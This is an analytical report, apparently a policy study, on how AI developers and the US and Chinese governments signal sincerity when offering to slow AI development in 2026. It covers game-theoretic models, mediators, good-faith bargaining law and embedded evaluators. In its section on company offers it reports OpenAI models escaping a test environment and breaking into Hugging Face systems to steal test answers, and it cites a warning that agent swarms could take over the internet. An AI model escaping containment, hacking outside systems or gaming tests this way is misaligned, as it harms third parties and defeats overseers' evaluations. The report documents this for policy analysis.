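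Neither sunk costs nor instalment costs can separate a restrained A from an aggressive one. A restrained A would give up as much as 10 units to avoid an attack, while an aggressive A would give up as much as 40, because being believed turns a loss of 10 into a gain of 30. A signal that deterred the aggressive A would therefore have to take more than 40 units, but the restrained A would accept it only if it took less than 10.

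A can prevent war by tying its hands, without revealing its type. If A arranges to lose at least 30 units should it dominate B, even an aggressive A will leave B alone, so B has no reason to attack. A deposit of 30 that A would forfeit has the same effect. In one variant, an aggressive A is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once. A large enough penalty, at least 40 in this variant, then also reveals A's type.

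It is hard to find a penalty that will still matter later, because a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. A's leaders may also change. Patell and Guest show that B holds off only if the chance of a restrained state turning aggressive is at most *c* ÷ *V*<sub>B</sub>, or 20 per cent here. But a penalty that deters an aggressive state should also deter a restrained one that later turns aggressive, so the limit strictly applies to the chance that future leaders will want domination too much for the penalty to deter them.

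| Proposed signal | Patell and Guest's assessment |
|---|---|
| Private diplomatic assurances | Weak alone, but useful for negotiating stronger measures |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Weak alone, because rivals may not notice and people change |
| Public promises to respect other countries' sovereignty | Probably not enough, because voters may forgive a broken promise to a rival |
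| Instructing AI models to respect sovereignty | Some value as a signal, but models don't reliably follow such instructions |
| Giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action | Raises the political cost of breaking a promise |
| Leaving assets with a third party | Among the more promising, but untried and politically difficult |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Potentially very strong, but hard to verify and to protect from deception |
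| Systems that disable key American assets after a first strike | Potentially strong, but false evidence might trigger them |

Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit and placing them in a country where the United States has little control. American companies could still use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

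Patell and Guest also think that several weak measures together might be enough, because a real rival would be uncertain about the threat. Suppose B puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 60 per cent, the chance that A would then get one at 60 per cent, and the chance that A would abuse it at 70 per cent. The overall chance of domination is about 25 per cent, so B attacks. If the measures lower the chance of abuse to 50 per cent, the overall chance falls to 18 per cent and B does not attack. This argument is persuasive, but the measures could backfire. New rules on secret AI weapons, for example, might convince a rival that such weapons were coming.

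### Conditional commitments

A developer that offers to slow down first may end up slowing down alone. It can avoid this with a conditional commitment, which takes effect only if enough others join. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a party that makes a binding commitment of this kind gets a payoff of 3 if the other side joins and 2 if it doesn't, so it avoids the payoff of 1 from holding back alone.

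A developer's conditional promise to stop should take effect once enough developers have made the same promise. If each promises to stop only after the others have stopped, nobody stops. *Using AI and cryptography to make cooperation rational*, an essay about agreements between AI laboratories, describes a strict version proposed by the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Each player submits a computer program that cooperates only if the other player's program is identical, so neither can gain by submitting a different one.

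The number of others who must join also matters. If a developer has three rivals and each is 80 per cent likely to join, there is a 51 per cent chance that all three will, but a 90 per cent chance that at least two will. Requiring only two makes a slowdown more likely but may leave one rival racing.

A party feigning interest can set a condition it expects nobody to meet, much as a government can demand inspections it expects a rival to refuse. It might insist that a particularly reluctant competitor join, or leave the condition vague enough that it can later dispute whether it was met.

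An insincere conditional offer does limited harm because nobody has to hold back until the condition is met, though regulators may waste time waiting. They waste less if the offer has a deadline and a precise condition. The other parties can also test the offer by joining, or by asking whether it would still hold if the reluctant rival stayed out. An insincere party might still join and then cheat, which only verification can deter.

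Conditions can also keep sincere parties from reaching an agreement. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, two AI agents commit to ways of bargaining before they start. If one locks in a demand for half of a resource and the other locks in a demand for 70 per cent, they can't agree. An agent may therefore do better to make only partial commitments early. DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are credible and that there is no private information, so the model doesn't cover parties that feign interest.

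### Staged agreements

Parties can also divide an agreement into small steps and check each one before taking the next. Two governments might start by exchanging incident reports, then let inspectors into one data centre, and only later limit training runs.

Suppose an agreement has ten steps. Each step gives each side 3 units if both comply. A party that cheats gains 10 units, the other side loses 10, and the agreement ends. A pretender that cheats at the first step gets 10 units. If it complies nine times and cheats at the last step, it gets 27 + 10 = 37. The other side still ends up 17 units ahead, because it gained 27 before it lost 10.

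But if the victim expects cheating at the tenth step, it will stop after the ninth. The pretender will then cheat at the ninth, so the victim will want to stop after the eighth, and so on back to the first step. Leaving the number of steps open can prevent this. If there is always at least a 70 per cent chance of another step, complying is worth at least 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 units on average, so even a pretender has no reason to cheat.

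A party's good behaviour is weak evidence of what it wants if the other side strictly rewards cooperation and punishes cheating. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which this policy gives hostile states a strong reason to behave well for the time being. A state that follows it gets more cooperation but learns less about whom it is dealing with, while a less responsive state learns more but gives up some cooperation. Governments negotiating over AI should therefore be wary of treating years of punctual incident reports as evidence that a rival would also keep to a pause.

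Moving in small steps limits the damage from cheating only if each step puts little at risk. A government can't take back what inspectors have learned, and a breakout might give the cheater a lasting lead. The riskiest steps should come late, and before each step, each side should check that it could survive the other side cheating.

### Mediators who know both sides' limits

A neutral mediator can ask each side in confidence for the worst terms it would accept, then tell them whether a deal is possible, so neither has to reveal its limit to the other. *Using AI and cryptography to make cooperation rational* proposes giving this job to a language model that runs on secure hardware, which hides the data even from the computer's owner. The laboratories would approve the model's instructions in advance. The model would report either the minimum terms of a possible deal or that no deal exists.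 If the attempt failed, it would delete what it had learned. The essay presents the proposal as an untested sketch.

A pretender can lie to the mediator as easily as to the other side. If the mediator proposes the midpoint between the limits the two sides report, each side can get better terms by misstating its limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that no mediator without outside funds can in general remove this incentive to lie and still secure every worthwhile deal.

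A party that wants no deal can use the mediator to find out the other side's limit. If that limit is between 0 and 100, the party can start by submitting 50, see whether a deal is possible, and halve the remaining range each time. Seven submissions would locate the limit to within one unit. The mediator should therefore accept only one submission from each side, and require both to sign if it finds a deal. A false submission then risks committing the pretender to terms it doesn't want.

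The mediator also has to be careful about what it says after a failure. The essay suggests that it might report how close the parties came. But in talks between two parties about a single number, this would reveal each party's submission to the other. A party that submitted 40 and heard that the gap was 15 would know that the other had submitted 55.

### Sincerity in American labour law

Courts and tribunals have long had to decide whether someone was negotiating in good faith. American law requires employers and unions to meet at reasonable times and bargain in good faith, but does not require them to make concessions or agree. It allows hard bargaining, in which a party wants a deal but only on its own terms, and prohibits surface bargaining, in which an employer pretends to negotiate while intending to avoid an agreement.

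The US labor case *ACL Corporation d/b/a Atlanta Hilton and Tower* (1984) shows how difficult it is to tell hard bargaining from feigned bargaining. A hotel had answered its union's proposals by repeatedly asking for a one-year extension of the existing contract. A judge found that the hotel had no serious intention of reaching an agreement. On the same undisputed facts, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that decides such cases, called this hard bargaining, noting that the hotel had attended 13 sessions, accepted the union's sick-leave proposal in principle and eventually offered a pay rise of 20 cents an hour.

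The union had also asked to see the hotel's accounts. Under a 1956 Supreme Court ruling, an employer that says it can't afford a pay rise may have to prove it. The Board decided that the hotel had said only that it wouldn't pay more, so it could keep its accounts private. A similar rule would be useful in AI talks. A government could refuse inspections without giving a reason, but if it claimed that they cost too much, it would have to show its figures.

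The Eighth Circuit reached the opposite result in *National Labor Relations Board v. Hardesty Company, Inc* (2002). A concrete company began talks with a new union in October 1995. After several months of progress, it proposed to freeze wages and abolish overtime, bonuses and the retirement plan. It also changed the employees' health insurance without consulting the union. The court said such tough proposals alone might have been lawful, but supervisors had told employees that the union would last only a year and that the company would wait for another vote. The court agreed with the Board that the company had never intended to reach an agreement.

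The last bargaining session took place in September 1996, and the court ruled in October 2002. A company that wanted to stall for a year could therefore expect to succeed long before any court stopped it. In extreme cases, the NLRB can make the offender repay the other side's negotiating expenses, but the delay may be worth much more to the offender than the repayment.

### The duty to negotiate between states

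The International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states, applies a similar test. In 1995, Greece and what is now North Macedonia agreed to negotiate over the latter's name, and Greece later accused its neighbour of negotiating in bad faith. The court held in *Application of Interim Accord* (2011) that states with a duty to negotiate must make the talks meaningful but need not reach an agreement. It required "clear and convincing evidence" of bad faith, and said that 16 years without a settlement did not prove it.

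The judges concluded that Greece had not proved that North Macedonia negotiated in bad faith. Politicians on both sides had made inflexible public statements, but the United Nations mediator had said that the parties were negotiating in earnest. North Macedonia had also been willing to hold a referendum on one of his proposed names, which Greece rejected. A mediator can therefore serve as a witness, which gives a party that is only feigning interest a reason to avoid one.

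These rulings and the precedents they cite treat the following conduct as possible evidence of bad faith:

| Conduct | American labour law | International Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying without good reason | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduling meetings arbitrarily or breaking off contact | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing to consider any change of position | Only with other evidence | Yes |
| Ignoring agreed procedures | Not listed | Yes |
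| Sending negotiators without enough authority | Yes | Not listed |
| Withdrawing terms already agreed | Yes | Not listed |
| Making unreasonable demands, or worse offers without a convincing reason | Yes | Not listed |
| Changing the matter under discussion without consultation | Yes | Not listed |
| Going around the other side's representatives | Yes | Not listed |
| Revealing contrary intentions away from the table | Yes | Considered, but not decisive |

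One of these signs, sending negotiators without the power to agree, also appeared only among the stallers in Glozman and colleagues' experiment.

States usually have no legal duty to negotiate unless they have accepted one. The International Court of Justice's *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018) reviewed decades of Chilean statements about giving landlocked Bolivia access to the Pacific. In 1975, Chile offered Bolivia a strip of coast in exchange for an equal area of land, provided that Peru agreed. A 1929 treaty gave Peru a say, so this condition had a legal basis, even if it might look like a pretext. Peru proposed shared sovereignty instead, which neither Chile nor Bolivia accepted, and Bolivia broke off relations with Chile in 1978. The court found that Chile had never taken on a legal obligation to negotiate, according to the United Nations Office of Legal Affairs' summary, *Obligation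 to negotiate access to the Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)* (2023). Governments that say they are ready to discuss AI limits are probably just as free to change their minds.

### Which mistake costs more

However good the evidence, a party will sometimes trust a pretender or turn away someone sincere. If it would lose *L* by trusting a pretender and gain *G* by cooperating with a sincere party, it should cooperate when the chance that the other side is sincere is at least *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*). For an incident hotline, *L* might be 1 and *G* 4, so a 20 per cent chance is enough. For a pause that a cheater could exploit to take a decisive lead, *L* might be 20 and *G* 5, so the chance would have to be at least 80 per cent.

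Trusting a party that is feigning interest is a worse mistake than turning away a sincere one when the resulting loss is permanent or happens too quickly for a response. The opposite is true when the alternative to an agreement is a dangerous race, when the offer may not come again, or when the first step is small and easy to check.

International judges demand convincing proof of bad faith, which protects sincere parties but lets some pretenders escape. The judges have good reason to be careful, since a finding of bad faith could release the other side from its own obligations. But a government that may face a breakout can't wait for that much proof. The experiments suggest that people make both mistakes. Yoder and Haynes's players often failed to cooperate with sincere partners, and the people negotiating with Glozman and colleagues' stallers didn't notice the stalling.

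Better verification can make it less important to judge the other side correctly. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, a leader that keeps its own promise should accept light monitoring only if it is at least 64 per cent sure that the follower is honest. With heavier monitoring, it can agree at the start of the pause without knowing whether the follower is honest.

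## AI companies' offers to slow down if others do

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause its work if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if its rivals did not pause theirs. By September it was asking those rivals to slow down with it, and several of their leaders agreed. That autumn, outside researchers measured Anthropic's pace and found that it had roughly doubled in a year.

### How the offers changed during 2026

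Anthropic's original promise, made in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, was not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that this could have forced the company to pause while its competitors continued. The policy's February 2026 version omitted that commitment.

The withdrawal is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. Holding back alone is a player's worst outcome in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, so a company that wants a joint slowdown and one that would rather race have the same reason to drop such a promise. The episode does show how easily a company can release itself from a promise. A public promise constrains a company only if breaking it harms the company, and three months later investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

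On 4 June, Anthropic warned in its report *When AI Builds Itself* that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years. The company wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) sets out the conditions for a pause: well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Five days after its report, Anthropic released two new models, which broke no promise because nobody had met the conditions.

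In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. It didn't ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause.

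In an essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the entire internet. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators immediately, which is one of the three steps in his plan. The other two, joint limits among companies in democratic countries and a deal with authoritarian governments, depend on others.

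Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. According to the Los Angeles Times, he also wrote that pacing would be worth it and that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be". That promise would be impossible to verify because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone. Musk also said that development needed to slow down.

Mascellino reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the White House accord of 29 September. Each signer promises to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or test method.

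| Date in 2026 | Statement or action | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic favours a pause if other leading laboratories join | Cheap talk about a conditional commitment |
| 28 July | Staff ask Washington for tools to pace development | Cheap talk |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes joint limits on the rate of progress | Cheap talk about a conditional commitment |
| 12 September | Amodei promises to admit evaluators whatever others do | Public promise, which Anthropic began to keep in October |
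| 12 September | Altman promises the same access | Public promise, which OpenAI has kept in part |
| September | Musk agrees that development should slow | Cheap talk |
| September | OpenAI puts off its share listing | Costly action, with other possible motives |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary public promise |
| 15 October | Anthropic gives evaluators employee-like access | Costly action |
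| 16 November | OpenAI announces assessors on narrower terms | Costly action on a smaller scale |

The offers to slow down fall short of conditional commitments, which must specify who has to join and what the company would then do. Fudan University's analysts complained in June that Anthropic had expressed only a vague willingness to take part. Amodei's second step is more detailed, but it describes what companies should agree to and doesn't bind Anthropic to anything until they agree. The costly actions in the table affect how open a company is or when it raises money, and none directly slows its research.

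### What embedded evaluators can check

Amodei compares embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access, to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators are supposed to watch how a company trains its models, check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty, have more limited access. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

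A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of their arrangements. The table compares these terms with those of METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

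| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, by Amodei's promise | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | Must inform OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff it hasn't pre-approved | OpenAI decides on every request for more |
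| Publication | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what its staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,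 welcomes the programme but notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

These restrictions do less harm if evaluators can describe them. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce will publish a record of its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. Readers may suspect the worst about missing information, which gives OpenAI some reason to agree to requests.

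METR has already shown that outsiders can measure how fast a company's AI is improving. In a review separate from the embedding programme, it spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and also interviewed staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought the main reason was help from AI.

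The estimate has a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If Anthropic promised to slow from twice the earlier rate to one and a half times, both figures would lie inside that range, and METR might be unable to tell whether the company had done so. Repeated measurements with the same method should detect a change more reliably than a single one, but for now evaluators could probably confirm only a drastic slowdown.

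The public also has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. The facts that would prove how fast a company is moving are often the ones its rivals most want, which is the security problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections. The concern is plausible, but a company hiding something embarrassing could raise it too.

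Six people are also very few for a company of this size. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security consultant who doubts that they can audit a frontier laboratory at all. If a company's files contained 20 serious problems, each in a different document, and evaluators had time to read a random tenth of the files, they would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one problem but would miss 18 on average. A small team can therefore show that a company has a serious problem much more easily than it can show that the company has none. Evaluators in one company also cannot see what its competitors are doing, which a conditional slowdown requires, so every participant would have to admit evaluators.

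Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, so they evidently expected openness to hurt them. Anthropic later gave way on part of this. METR's criticism then appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, an awkward time for a company that depends on its reputation for safety. But giving evaluators access doesn't require a company to slow AI development, and NDTV reports that companies present evaluators as a way to avoid slowing down. Anthropic's decision to admit METR is therefore fairly good evidence that it will accept scrutiny, but weak evidence that it would slow its own development.

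### Reasons to doubt the offers

The suspicion that Anthropic's warnings are marketing is based mainly on timing. The company filed confidentially for a share listing on 1 June, three days before it published *When AI Builds Itself*. It listed on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Analysts at Fudan University argue that a reputation for safety makes the company more valuable, and that its figures on dangerous self-improvement also advertise its technical lead. The incentive is large, since a reputation that added even 1 per cent to the valuation would be worth about $15 billion.

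The timing is weak evidence, because preparations for the listing ran from June to November and almost anything Anthropic said about pacing in those months would have looked suspicious. Fudan's analysts also find it telling that Amodei didn't sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. His explanation is convenient for him but reasonable. He says a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones.

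Anthropic's share filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next, potentially giving the company an advantage over competitors, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The filing is probably a better guide to the company's plans than an essay, because investors can sue over false statements in a filing. But it doesn't contradict the essay. Self-improving AI can be profitable for the company that builds it and dangerous for everyone, and a company that believed both would race to build it while asking for a way to stop.

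The Center for AI Safety (a research and advocacy group) and a coalition of prominent figures published the "MisAnthropic Statement" the day before the listing. According to the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reports that the number later passed 1,000. The signers disagree widely about AI. They include supporters of faster development and a co-founder of xAI, Musk's AI company, so some may have had motives besides safety.

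The statement's supporters also point to the commitment that Anthropic dropped in February and accuse the company of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York. The lobbying charge is potentially the most damaging, because a law that bound every developer would meet the condition Anthropic says it is waiting for, and a company that sincerely wanted to slow down should welcome one. Such a company might still object to a badly written bill, so judging the charge would require comparing each amendment Anthropic sought with the text it wanted to change.

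A leader in the race may also want a slowdown for commercial reasons. Suppose the leading developer earns 10 units a month while it is ahead and spends 4 of them on research. If rivals have a 5 per cent chance of overtaking it each month, it stays ahead for 20 months on average and makes a profit of 6 × 20 = 120 units. If every developer halves its research, the leader spends 2 units a month. If the monthly chance of being overtaken also halves, it stays ahead for 40 months on average and makes 8 × 40 = 320 units. The slowdown raises its profit by 200 units, whether or not it cares about safety.

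In June, Holger Mueller, an analyst whom Fudan's analysts cite, wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition or to slow its rivals while it regrouped. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few powerful American laboratories deciding how fast everyone may develop AI.

Such a leader wants an agreement, so its interest isn't feigned, but it misstates its reasons. It would probably comply while it was ahead and look for a way out once a rival caught up. The theory also predicts that companies further behind will object. Gomez did, but Musk didn't, and he had also signed the 2023 letter.

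The same suspicion applies between countries. According to The Decoder's summary, an essay Amodei published in June described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. In September he argued that pacing could give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that China was being asked to accept second place. Tighter chip controls might also be a sincere bargaining tactic, because a rival that finds racing more expensive may settle for less, as in Spaniel's model. But the controls would benefit an American company just as much without an agreement.

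Fudan's analysts add that Anthropic reportedly sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations while it was calling for a global pause. They conclude that company initiatives without state enforcement risk becoming tools of geopolitical competition. Their analysis predates the evaluator programme, which partly addresses their complaint that a company can claim to have slowed down while continuing in private. They also rely on critics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating how close self-improvement was. METR's findings weaken that criticism, though METR agrees that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

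METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company exaggerating the danger to impress investors would have overstated the acceleration. Understating it would make more sense for a company that wanted to postpone the duties attached to a threshold, though it could also be an honest mistake about something hard to measure.

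### Reasons to take them seriously

OpenAI's decision not to list its shares this year is the clearest counterexample to the marketing theory, because a company that talked about safety only to sell shares would have sold them. OpenAI said it was holding off while it continued its safety work. It also had a financial reason to wait, since investors might have valued the company lower after the Hugging Face incident. California later sued OpenAI over what the state called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

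Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department shows that the company will sometimes accept a loss for a stated principle. It refused to drop contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Fudan's analysts see the dispute as part of a safety brand. If so, the brand was expensive to maintain, and a company that was only pretending would have been tempted to give in. But the dispute was about how customers use AI, and a company may hold firm on that without being willing to slow down AI development.

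The antitrust risk of a joint slowdown explains why the companies have no shared speed limit, and it gives them a real reason to make their offers conditional on government action. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination will need official support. But the law doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself, and Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before working on safety. A company can also legally propose exact terms to the government whose approval it wants, so antitrust law doesn't excuse it from saying what limit it would accept.

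Pressure from staff may make the offers harder to abandon. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning shortly before the September statements, and the 1,200 signers of the July letter include people the companies would struggle to replace. An executive who broke a promise to them would risk losing some of them to a competitor. In Fearon's terms, this ties the company's hands, but only as far as employees are willing to leave. Staff may also sincerely support an offer that management makes for tactical reasons.

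### What would tell the readings apart

An offer to slow down if others do carries little risk when the others are unlikely to agree. Suppose a company that wants no slowdown would lose 50 units by joining one and earns 2 units of public credit by offering to. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone else will agree, its expected loss is half a unit, which is less than the credit, so it makes the offer. In general, the company gains from offering whenever the chance of agreement is below *b* ÷ *C*, where *b* is the credit and *C* is the loss from slowing down. In this example, that limit is 4 per cent.

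Many observers thought the cooperation needed for a slowdown was very unlikely. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called it "highly unrealistic" in September. When cooperation seems this unlikely, sincere and insincere companies would both make the offer, so the offer alone should hardly change anyone's opinion of a company.

A sincere company and a pretender would behave differently if agreement became more likely. At a 20 per cent chance of agreement, the pretender's expected loss rises to 10 units, and it would do better to withdraw or add conditions. Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as pretending, and expects a sincere company to stand by its offer 90 per cent of the time and a pretender 30 per cent. The chance that the company is sincere then rises to 75 per cent if it stands by the offer and falls to about 13 per cent if it doesn't.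 Governments could run this test cheaply by offering a narrow antitrust clearance for talks about pace and seeing which companies propose a specific figure.

A leading company that offers to slow down only to keep its lead would gladly honor the offer, so its motives need a different test. It could be asked to slow down more than the companies behind it. A company worried mainly about catastrophe should accept a somewhat smaller lead, while one protecting its market position would refuse. Refusal would be weaker evidence of that motive if the company feared that whoever overtook it would be more reckless.

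More evidence on both leading companies should arrive soon. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, and the final terms will show whether the present limits were temporary. McCandlish has promised a report on how Anthropic views its own speed and where it stands against its scaling policy. If that report confirms that Anthropic has crossed a threshold, what the company does on its own will be more informative than another call for rivals to join it.

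## Bargaining between the United States and China over AI safety, 2024 to 2026

American AI companies want their government's backing before they slow down together, and a slowdown that left out China might give Chinese laboratories the lead. The effect of the companies' offers therefore depends partly on talks between the two governments. Since May 2024, the United States and China have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, that officials should keep discussing AI, and that each country should be able to warn the other of an AI incident. Neither country has promised to slow down or admit inspectors.

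### Geneva and Peru, 2024

The first high-level talks on the dangers of AI took place near San Francisco in 2023. Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). A large American delegation arrived with high hopes for formal talks in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls on chips.

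China may have shown interest in AI safety so that it could discuss chips with the Americans. But a government that sincerely cared about safety might have done the same if it thought export controls were a greater threat than runaway AI. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Officials who expected a trap would have asked about export controls no matter how worried they were about AI.

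In Peru that November, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The promise is almost impossible to verify, because neither country will show the other its command systems. It is also easy to keep, since neither government has an obvious reason to let AI launch its missiles. Sullivan valued the agreement mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found that they weren't interested.

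### Beijing, May 2026

The administration changed its mind because of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Los Angeles Times reports that the model's skill at breaking into computer systems alarmed officials in both countries, who quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026.

During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Avcioglu (2026) also quotes him as saying that the United States could hold such discussions "because we are in the lead", and that he doubted they would be the same if China were equally far ahead.

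Specialists disagreed about what the visit had achieved. A governance centre at Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

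### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, in New York. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. He wanted the two sides to share "common goals and common threats", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

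Greer said the AI agenda did not include export controls. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue. China's first response was noncommittal. Li called the talks "not bad", and the official Chinese account mentioned AI but not the American proposal.

Xi accepted the proposal within a week, during his state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times describes both in nearly the same words. The United States got the channel it had asked for, though without details of how it would work.

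China got no relief from chip controls, but it got other things it wanted. The two governments endorsed tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods from each side and extended their trade truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. China may also have won a small change in wording. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, both governments' lists put "respect" first.

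Both governments had by then rejected the AI companies' calls to slow down. China's foreign ministry dismissed them as "fear-mongering", The Business Times reports. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump asked American companies not to slow down, and shortly before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position. At the summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

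The two countries still disagreed about who should write any rules. After the summit, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether it had adopted the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and alerts. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

### Shenzhen and the weeks after it

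Bessent raised expectations for the next summit in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but said they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

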